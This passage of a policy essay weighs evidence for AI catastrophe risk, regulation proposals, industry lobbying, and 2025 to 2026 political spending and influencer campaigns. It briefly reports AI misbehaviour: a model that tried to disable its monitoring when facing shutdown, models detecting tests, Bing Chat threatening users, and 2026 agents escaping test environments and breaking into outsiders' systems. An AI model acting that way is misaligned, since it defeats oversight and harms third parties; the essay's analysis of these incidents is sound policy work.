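Bengio's group called the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in what AI can do may leave them unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these make developers produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including requirements to register large models, report serious incidents, commission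 outside risk assessments and protect whistleblowers.

The two-country example can show when this argument works. Suppose a government puts p at 0.1, too low to justify cutting alone, and a reporting rule would provide the same evidence as the study in that example. The finding has an 18 percent chance of appearing, and if it does, a cut gains the country $10 billion. Before anyone knows what the reports will contain, the rule is therefore worth 18 percent of that, or $1.8 billion. The rule is worth nothing to a government that already puts p at 0.9, because it would cut whatever the reports contained. It is also worth nothing to one that puts p below 3.5 percent, because it would not cut alone even after the finding. So a reporting rule is most useful to people who are unsure, and a convinced sceptic can consistently reject one.

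Casper and colleagues answer two objections. Companies call such rules burdensome, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to take some of the most demanding steps on the list. Opponents also fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. Their argument is persuasive on principle, but they don't address the possibility that lawmakers will misread a report or use it selectively.

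By one count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of fifteen measures and partly adopted five. The United States had one, a government institute that studies AI safety.

They also doubt that evidence will appear if governments wait, because developers and researchers look harder for some harms than others. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing an explanation of the cause. A run of good results can also mislead, as it did the engineers of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986.

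Their comparison with older doubt campaigns is less convincing. They quote 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 climate paper by Fred Singer and a letter on SB 1047 from Lofgren and other representatives, and ask readers to guess which is which. The quotes sound alike, but calls for more evidence sound alike whether or not they are justified. Lofgren also wanted action on the harms she thought proven. A better criticism is that the representatives called the risks the bill addressed "hypothetical" and, in the same sentence, worried about the bill's equally hypothetical effect on American competitiveness. DuPont applied the same uneven standard in 1975.

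Casper and colleagues also point out that the 2024 article did not list the business ties of five of its authors, who included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of several AI companies. A notice added in October 2024 said that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them. Readers should have been told about these ties, and the omission fits one of the warning signs for manufactured doubt. But the ties don't predict what these people recommended next. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, later co-led the expert group that Newsom set up around the time of his veto, which favoured many of the measures that Casper and colleagues wanted.

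### Lessons from the internet, tobacco and energy

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any particular bill. It counts prediction, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, along with observed harm. It argues that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The example makes the report's case look easier to make than it is, because physicists could predict the explosion from a well-tested theory, whereas the report describes the methods for testing AI as "nascent and ad hoc".

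They conclude from the history of the internet that early design choices are hard to undo. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was meant to count connected machines but disabled 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained as the network became commercial. This history is relevant to Dickinson's preference for existing law, because a court can punish an offender without making anyone repair the system.

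Governments should require disclosure early, because tobacco companies knew more than their customers about the risks and kept it to themselves. Somebody independent has to check what companies disclose, because the tobacco companies also distorted evidence that was already public. Bommasani and colleagues add that secrecy was expensive for the industry, whose 1998 settlement with the states required payments of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. They also note that weak federal rules prevented states from adopting stronger ones. That example is in tension with Lofgren's view, stated in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), that Congress should handle AI risk.

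Bommasani and colleagues draw lessons from the energy industry about the value of simulation and outside assessment. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down climate risk, six months after a Stanford engineer told its task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The researchers argue that third-party assessment would have given governments the evidence to respond sooner. They also cite the British government's Stern Review, which estimated that unchecked warming could cost at least 5 percent of world output a year and that cutting emissions would cost about 1 percent.

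They oversimplify this history in places. They call the companies' internal evidence "conclusive", which overlooks the doubts in Exxon's early papers, and they treat the percentage of Exxon's projections that proved accurate as a measure of how accurate the projections were. More importantly, governments had independent assessments of the climate from university and NASA scientists, who were forecasting about as well as Exxon's. Outside researchers can't build a frontier AI model or freely inspect a company's, so the lesson about independent assessors fits AI better than oil.

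Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the motives of oil and tobacco companies to AI developers, many of which have called for transparency. They also give cases in which regulation and industry coexisted. For example, the United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern design, and carmakers remained competitive.

### Who holds the evidence

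A 2024 index cited by Bommasani and colleagues scored fourteen major developers on openness. They averaged 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for what they were doing to reduce those risks and 15 percent for the effects of their models once in use. Developers also decide who may test a model and how. Many developers' terms of service forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, but researchers often have to do this to find out whether the safeguards work. Researchers who do so risk losing access or being sued, and in 2024 about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection.

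Technology companies also pay for much of the research. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, reports a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 percent of the AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Among those working on AI ethics, the figure was 97 percent. These figures are better evidence of widespread industry ties than of bias, because they count an old internship the same as a large current grant, and CFC makers also paid for some of the research that supported the ozone theory.

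However, AI developers have published much that makes their own products look dangerous, whereas Mobil's newspaper advertisements contained nothing comparable about oil. Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on what it can do and how they tested it. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. The next month Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In an earlier system card, OpenAI reported that a model which believed it was about to be shut down tried to disable its monitoring in 5 percent of tests.

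Hiscott accepts that this limits the comparison with tobacco, but mentions the cynical explanation that companies may be stressing the danger to present themselves as the only people able to manage it, so that regulators defer to them. A company doing this would be pushing p up, whereas a doubt campaign pushes it down, but the public would still be relying on the company's estimate. Bommasani and colleagues note that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so system cards may also understate a danger unintentionally.

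In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. These disclosures were more damaging than anything in a system card because the harm had reached outsiders. They also show the limits of relying on developers, since in one case the victim reported the intrusion before the developer had traced it to its own agents, and outside investigators later published a separate account.

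### What reaches American regulators

When an American agency considers a rule or requests information, anyone can send it written comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, published in November, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence in comments on AI to test the theory that companies gain control of regulators by supplying most of the technical information.

The researchers chose 40 consultations by ten federal agencies, all closely related to AI and all followed by some government response. From the 13,698 comments submitted, they removed near-identical copies from mass campaigns and submissions shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. This left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract citations and checked its output against 4,813 passages they had labelled by hand. The model found 81 to 90 percent of these passages, depending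 on their type, and about 80 percent of what it extracted was correct.

Tran and colleagues sorted the citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for differences between consultations and between organizations. The table gives the number of citations relative to a business comment of the same length.

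| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.4 | about 8 | no clear difference |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | no clear difference |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | no clear difference | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites and cited research articles 83 percent less often. They were no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work, and 38 organizations of several types accounted for 55 percent of self-citations. About 42 percent of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not passed peer review, and no type of commenter relied on them significantly more than the others. By contrast, Tran and colleagues cite an earlier study of comments on American tobacco rules, which found that opponents of the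 rules relied more on sources that were not peer-reviewed or had conflicts of interest.

Tran and colleagues conclude that companies are not overwhelming regulators with technical evidence through public comments, and their citation counts support this. They also call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen the choices before a regulator, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow them. Citation counts are not enough to justify these labels. In the model by Weatherall and colleagues, a propagandist misled policymakers using only genuine research, so a comment with forty citations may be more one-sided than a comment with four. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record what each citation was used to argue.

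They also suggest that the industry's calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, because companies submit so little evidence. That is possible, but the study did not record whether commenters wanted a rule, and its "business" category covers any company that commented, including many that do not develop AI. The comments also leave out other forms of influence. Companies can lobby officials in private, and some donors support super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections.

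### The case for waiting after the 2026 incidents

When Lofgren wrote to Wiener in 2024, the idea that AI might act outside its developers' control rested on laboratory tests and theory. Since the disclosures of 2026, it is no longer only a forecast. The disclosures do not resolve the rest of her objection, because the break-ins caused no mass casualties and involved no weapons.

How much these incidents should change someone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe depends on what that person expected beforehand. People who feared that developers would lose control of AI would have predicted incidents like these, but so would people who expected ordinary security failures, since the agents escaped during hacking exercises. The incidents should therefore change neither group's estimate much. They should do more to change the mind of anyone who had been confident that developers could keep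 their agents inside a test.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has narrowed in a similar way. Investigators can now begin to count how often agents leave their test environments and measure how long it takes anyone to notice. These figures could support rules on how developers contain and monitor their agents, without an estimate of extinction risk. But they can't be used to calibrate that estimate, just as a record of small kitchen fires is little help in estimating the chance that a whole city will burn.

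An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into other computers would challenge Dickinson's confidence in existing law. The American anti-hacking statute under which Morris was convicted punishes people who intentionally gain access without permission, and the agent's developer may not have intended that. Victims could still sue for negligence if they knew whose agent had attacked them, and a few such suits might show that general law is adequate for these cases.

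His argument that early rules protect large companies is as strong as it was. The known incidents involved large developers, which weakens Newsom's objection to a bill aimed at the biggest models but does not refute it, since smaller developers may have had undetected or unreported incidents.

A government can still reasonably wait before banning a type of model, because a ban may cost a great deal and the incidents provide little evidence about which models to ban. Delaying a requirement to report break-ins is harder to justify, because reporting would cost little and break-ins have already happened. Opponents of such a requirement can answer that OpenAI and Anthropic published what they found. Those disclosures are some evidence that voluntary reporting works, but only for incidents that somebody noticed and a company chose to reveal.

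## Organized campaigns over AI risk warnings, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's president was already one of the largest donors to a political network that opposed strict AI rules when the company disclosed, in the summer of 2026, that its agents had broken into another company's systems. The network argued mainly about the cost of rules and which government should write them, as the Global Climate Coalition had come to do by 1997. Others, including President Trump, disputed the danger itself. Some sceptics said wealthy donors, or the AI companies themselves, had manufactured the alarm.

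### Leading the Future and its donors

The network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake raised a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who opposed the regulations the industry preferred, and gave money to friendly politicians in both parties. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had been Fairshake's spokesman.

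The network has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, can buy issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

The super PAC must name its donors in federal filings. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, an investor in OpenAI, gave a combined $50 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The group opposes regulations that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and its spokesman says it wants a strong national framework. Such a framework would override state laws, and its strictness would depend on what Congress enacted.

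OpenAI says that the Brockmans donated to Leading the Future as private citizens and that the company does not direct the group. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, has gathered evidence that the two are more closely connected than this suggests. The Wall Street Journal reported that Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, joined early conversations about shaping industry-friendly policies. Lehane says he takes no part in the group's daily decisions. In June 2026 the director of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter. OpenAI denied being one, and the director may have meant Brockman. A Washington policy strategist wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" when describing Leading the Future's position. If so, the Brockmans' gift affected how lawmakers understood OpenAI, whether or not the company intended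 it.

By the end of September, Brockman had told staff he did not plan to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction", as Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

Anthropic has funded the other side, giving at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes a federal law overriding state rules, according to Reuters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the associated super PAC network, Public First. According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that its own money could not go to elections, but a gift for other purposes can free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic may also gain if stricter rules burden its rivals more than itself.

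The Intercept, which published Sledge's analysis, also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The network did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

### Opposing rules without disputing the danger

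The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which criticizes the industry, as saying that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety. If she is right, the network's election spending does not amount to an organized doubt campaign, because the network did not need to change anyone's estimate of the danger. A member of Congress who accepts every warning about AI may still vote against a bill for fear of losing her seat.

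Build American AI's advertisements call for a national standard instead of state rules, which is also ordinary lobbying. Its best-known campaign concerned China. In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz, who had received an offer herself, reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the goal was to present China's progress in AI as a serious threat to Americans. The suggested themes included jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

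In the two-country example, this message does not change p. Americans hear that the other country will not hold back, so a country that restrains itself will be worse off. The argument may be sound, because a rule that slows only American developers could let a less careful competitor take the lead. But viewers who do not know about the payment will mistake a paid opinion for a personal one. The climate coalition's paid editorial writers misled newspaper readers in the same way.

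In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) reported that more than a dozen conservative influencers had posted similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and he took the similarity as a hint of coordination. Even if they did coordinate, they were attacking a trade restriction, not the evidence that AI is dangerous.

Some of Build American AI's other activities come closer to deception. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for AI safety and transparency, found that Build American AI had paid a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. Johnston and Lorenz later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite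 sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posted a picture of an assault rifle in reply to a warning about AI. If Build American AI did run both accounts, it was inventing an extremist opponent to discredit real ones, which goes beyond anything the climate coalition is known to have done.

Researchers at four universities have more systematically compared the AI industry's methods with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes how they listed 27 patterns of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to serve companies instead of the public. They found 249 cases of these patterns in 100 news stories about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

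One of the most common patterns was "narrative capture", an attempt to influence officials' views or decisions, usually by saying that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape. Another was "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The researchers also found lobbying, political donations, former officials moving to AI companies, and retaliation against whistleblowers.

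The count shows what journalists reported around four prominent events, which may differ from what companies usually do. The researchers started from patterns that earlier scholars had found in other industries, so their search was likely to find similarities and miss methods peculiar to AI. They say they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. The two leading narratives are claims about the effects of regulation or the need for it, and some regulation does stifle innovation. The study is therefore better evidence that AI companies lobby like other large industries than that they cast doubt on scientific findings. All four events took place before Leading the Future existed.

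### The backlash after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a thread on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that this was "not a marketing stunt". The thread had 173 million views within about two weeks. A few days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed its call to control the speed of development.

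Critics of AI safety groups responded at once. Johnston (2026) tried to find out who they were in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the criticism. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and charted how often each appeared. The attacks included linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models), arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary, and calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has made AI risk one of its main causes.

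Johnston found that each line was long-standing but spiked right after Coxon resigned. He attributed much of the activity to an overlapping web of accounts that included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, the All-In podcast and two political groups, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He concluded that the critics were themselves running the kind of concerted messaging campaign they accused safety groups of running.

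The timing is weak evidence of coordination, because everybody was reacting to the same event. Posts praising Coxon must have spiked that week too. Johnston looked for accounts that promoted the criticism, so his collection can show that people close to the industry were active, but not what share of the criticism came from them. He reports heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, including some on the left who regard fears about AI as industry hype. Many of the industry accounts posted under their own names, and people with the same interest can repeat the same argument without coordinating. Payments, shared scripts or instructions would be stronger evidence of coordination.

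The nine lines also differ in what they attack. The argument from liability law, which Dickinson makes in a law review article, can be right even if AI is very dangerous. Calling someone woke is not an argument about AI. The attacks on METR are closer to the climate precedent, because outsiders depend on a few such organizations to check developers' claims, much as governments depended on the IPCC. But evaluators can have conflicts of interest and make mistakes, so criticism of them is not suspect in itself.

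In November Johnston's colleagues published the kind of evidence his analysis had lacked. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) reports that more than 80 influencers on X were likely paid, over more than a year, to promote articles that defended chip sales to China or attacked "AI doomers". The campaigns appear to have run through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. Most of the posts did not mention sponsorship, but one disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI.

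The payments are only "likely" because the investigators inferred them and did not see contracts or invoices. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* states the payments as fact in its headline, but acknowledges that nothing conclusively links the chipmaker Nvidia to the campaigns. It also reports that Urban Legend appeared to change its system for redirecting links after the watchdog contacted it. If someone did pay for the attacks on "doomers", the backlash was at least partly a funded campaign against the people giving the warnings, though influencers who took the money may still have believed what they posted.

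### The president's "hoax" post

Around the same time, Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he described talk of danger to humanity as a hoax designed to help China. The White House account also shared a Pentagon post saying that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

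The post disputes the danger directly. Calling the warnings a "hoax" also accuses the people giving them of knowing that they are false. That accusation fits Coxon poorly, since he probably gave up millions of dollars in equity when he resigned, and it is even harder to apply to academics who have nothing to sell.

Trump had his own economic reasons for the post. AI investment had driven much of the country's recent growth, and he had struck deals that tied the economy more closely to technology companies. Johnston thinks the critics' arguments had gained influence in the White House, but the sequence of events does not establish whether the critics persuaded Trump or already shared his view. Days later, Trump signed a voluntary agreement with six technology executives, who promised to work with independent auditors and keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems. Signing it was consistent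 with believing that AI might break into computers but would never take over the world.

### The charge that donors bought the alarm

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI.

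Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors close to effective altruism, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. She puts their combined spending at more than $1 billion, most of it from Moskovitz's organization, Open Philanthropy. She calls the movement top-down rather than grassroots.

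Her map is useful for the same reason as Brulle's study of climate think tanks. A reader who sees warnings from twenty organizations may think that twenty groups reached the same conclusion independently, when one donor funds most of them. Johnston also concedes that safety groups are numerous and well funded and deserve scepticism.

Like the $900 million in Brulle's study, the $1 billion figure does not measure what anyone spent on persuading the public. It covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk, and much of that work is technical research, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks went beyond what the map shows when he cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents and 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for a poll to show that donations caused the gap.

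Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction risk donors talk about. That counts against Sacks, because money spent on extinction warnings would be unlikely to make people worry about cheating. Adelstein also said that wealthy people's belief in a risk "isn't an argument against it". Open Philanthropy replied that it supports technological progress and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern about AI.

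In October 2025, Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had already suggested that some safety advocates were serving their own interests or those of billionaires. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate them.

The accusation can lower p even if nobody disputes any experiments. Suppose a government starts at p = 0.1 and hears a warning that an honest expert would give in nine out of ten severe cases and one out of ten harmless ones. If it trusts the expert, p rises to 0.5. Now suppose somebody persuades the government that there is an even chance a donor paid for the warning and would have done so whatever the truth was. Out of 100 cases, the warning would appear in 9.5 of the ten severe ones and 49.5 of the ninety harmless ones. p then rises only to 0.16, too low to justify acting alone,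 even though the accuser has not proved that anybody was bribed.

Discounting testimony because of a suspected financial motive is reasonable when the suspicion is reasonable. The discount should apply equally to a safety group that depends on one donor's grants and a think tank that depends on oil money. But it applies only to witnesses whose income depends on the warning.

### Warnings as a business strategy

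Other critics suspect the companies rather than the philanthropists. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the largest developers were presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors shortly before selling shares to the public. He thinks this builds a "moat" against smaller competitors. Conrad Stosz, former head of the federal agency that tests AI models, pointed out that the companies were promising to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from that agency.

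Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies have inverted the tobacco strategy. Cigarette makers asked for more research into a present harm, whereas AI executives, he says, talk about a future catastrophe to draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, and that none of them observed it. That September the president of the European Commission took up the language of extinction and praised voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

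Kayser-Bril's dates fit the theory, but she could have had other reasons to weaken the act, such as European companies' complaints about its cost. He thinks executives more likely noticed how well the message worked than agreed on it in secret. The 2023 letter is ambiguous too, since a company has good reason not to pause alone even if it sincerely wants everyone to pause.

Scott Alexander replies to these theories on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of whom he describes as academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10 percent or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio, who had no tie to a major AI company, began campaigning the same year. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award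 with them, is not worried and runs an AI company.

The survey is the best evidence against the claim that the warnings are marketing, because a university researcher gains nothing when OpenAI sells shares. It is weaker evidence against Weiss-Blatt, who could reply that academics have read the same donor-funded arguments as everyone else. Worried researchers may also be more likely to answer the survey. The answers are opinions about an unprecedented event, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept such opinions as measurements of risk.

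Alexander also points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

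The order of events makes it unlikely that these men invented the fear to sell a product. The Marshall Institute's founders likewise held their political views before they wrote about climate. But in the 2015 passage, Altman hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and someone who believes in the danger and counts himself among the good guys can sincerely want rules that favour his own company.

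The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about existential risk, which would be strange if they wanted publicity for that risk. This is good evidence that the warnings are not simply advertising. A company might still want its chief executive to control the message, since Coxon called for a pause while Amodei proposed embedded evaluators of the kind Anthropic had offered to accept.

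Some of the criticism does not depend on insincerity. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that public discussion of executives' opinions and moral character helps them by displacing discussion of regulating their companies. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and advised Coxon before Coxon resigned. He believes in the danger more strongly than most of the people he criticizes, and he fears that the companies' statements may "dissipate and redirect" the public's demand for action.

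JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that a threat serious enough to demand urgent help from governments is also serious enough to demand binding rules for the companies, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. By that standard, the companies' record is mixed. Anthropic has paid to defend state laws, and a spokesperson said it had been calling for regulation for years. OpenAI lost time when it paused training of its most advanced models in September. Meanwhile, its president co-funded a network that worked to defeat legislators who wrote binding rules.

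### What the money achieved in the midterm elections

The most expensive fight was over one of those legislators, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI. He ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge puts the total for both networks slightly lower, at $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries. The money may have kept Bores out of Congress, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

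Both networks then largely avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. He and the campaign finance experts he interviewed think the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The biggest exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Two Republican House candidates, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost after American Mission spent more than $500,000 on each. Republicans backed by Public First fared badly too. The group did better with Democrats and transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who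 wrote SB 1047 and was leading his race at the time of TechCrunch's report, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money crypto and AI super PACs spent on competitive races backed losing candidates. Most of the $250 million came from crypto groups, so her figures reflect Fairshake's record more than Leading the Future's. Stan reports that White counted $79 million from AI groups alone, across 68 seats.

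The election results are poor evidence of what voters think about catastrophic risk. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes the Republican losses to the Iran war and rising costs. A national swing of that size would have defeated many of the industry's candidates whatever their views on AI. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, but the question combined the two subjects, and many people oppose data centers because of electricity bills. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures the same night. In September the pollster David Shor had ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues in importance, although 64 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

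Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million and plans to spend again in 2028. Democrats won the House, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey promising technology executives a flood of subpoenas. Researchers got some of the tobacco companies' internal papers through Congress. If Markey and his colleagues follow through, they could obtain contracts with influencer agencies, messages between OpenAI and Leading the Future, and technology companies' private estimates of the danger of AI.
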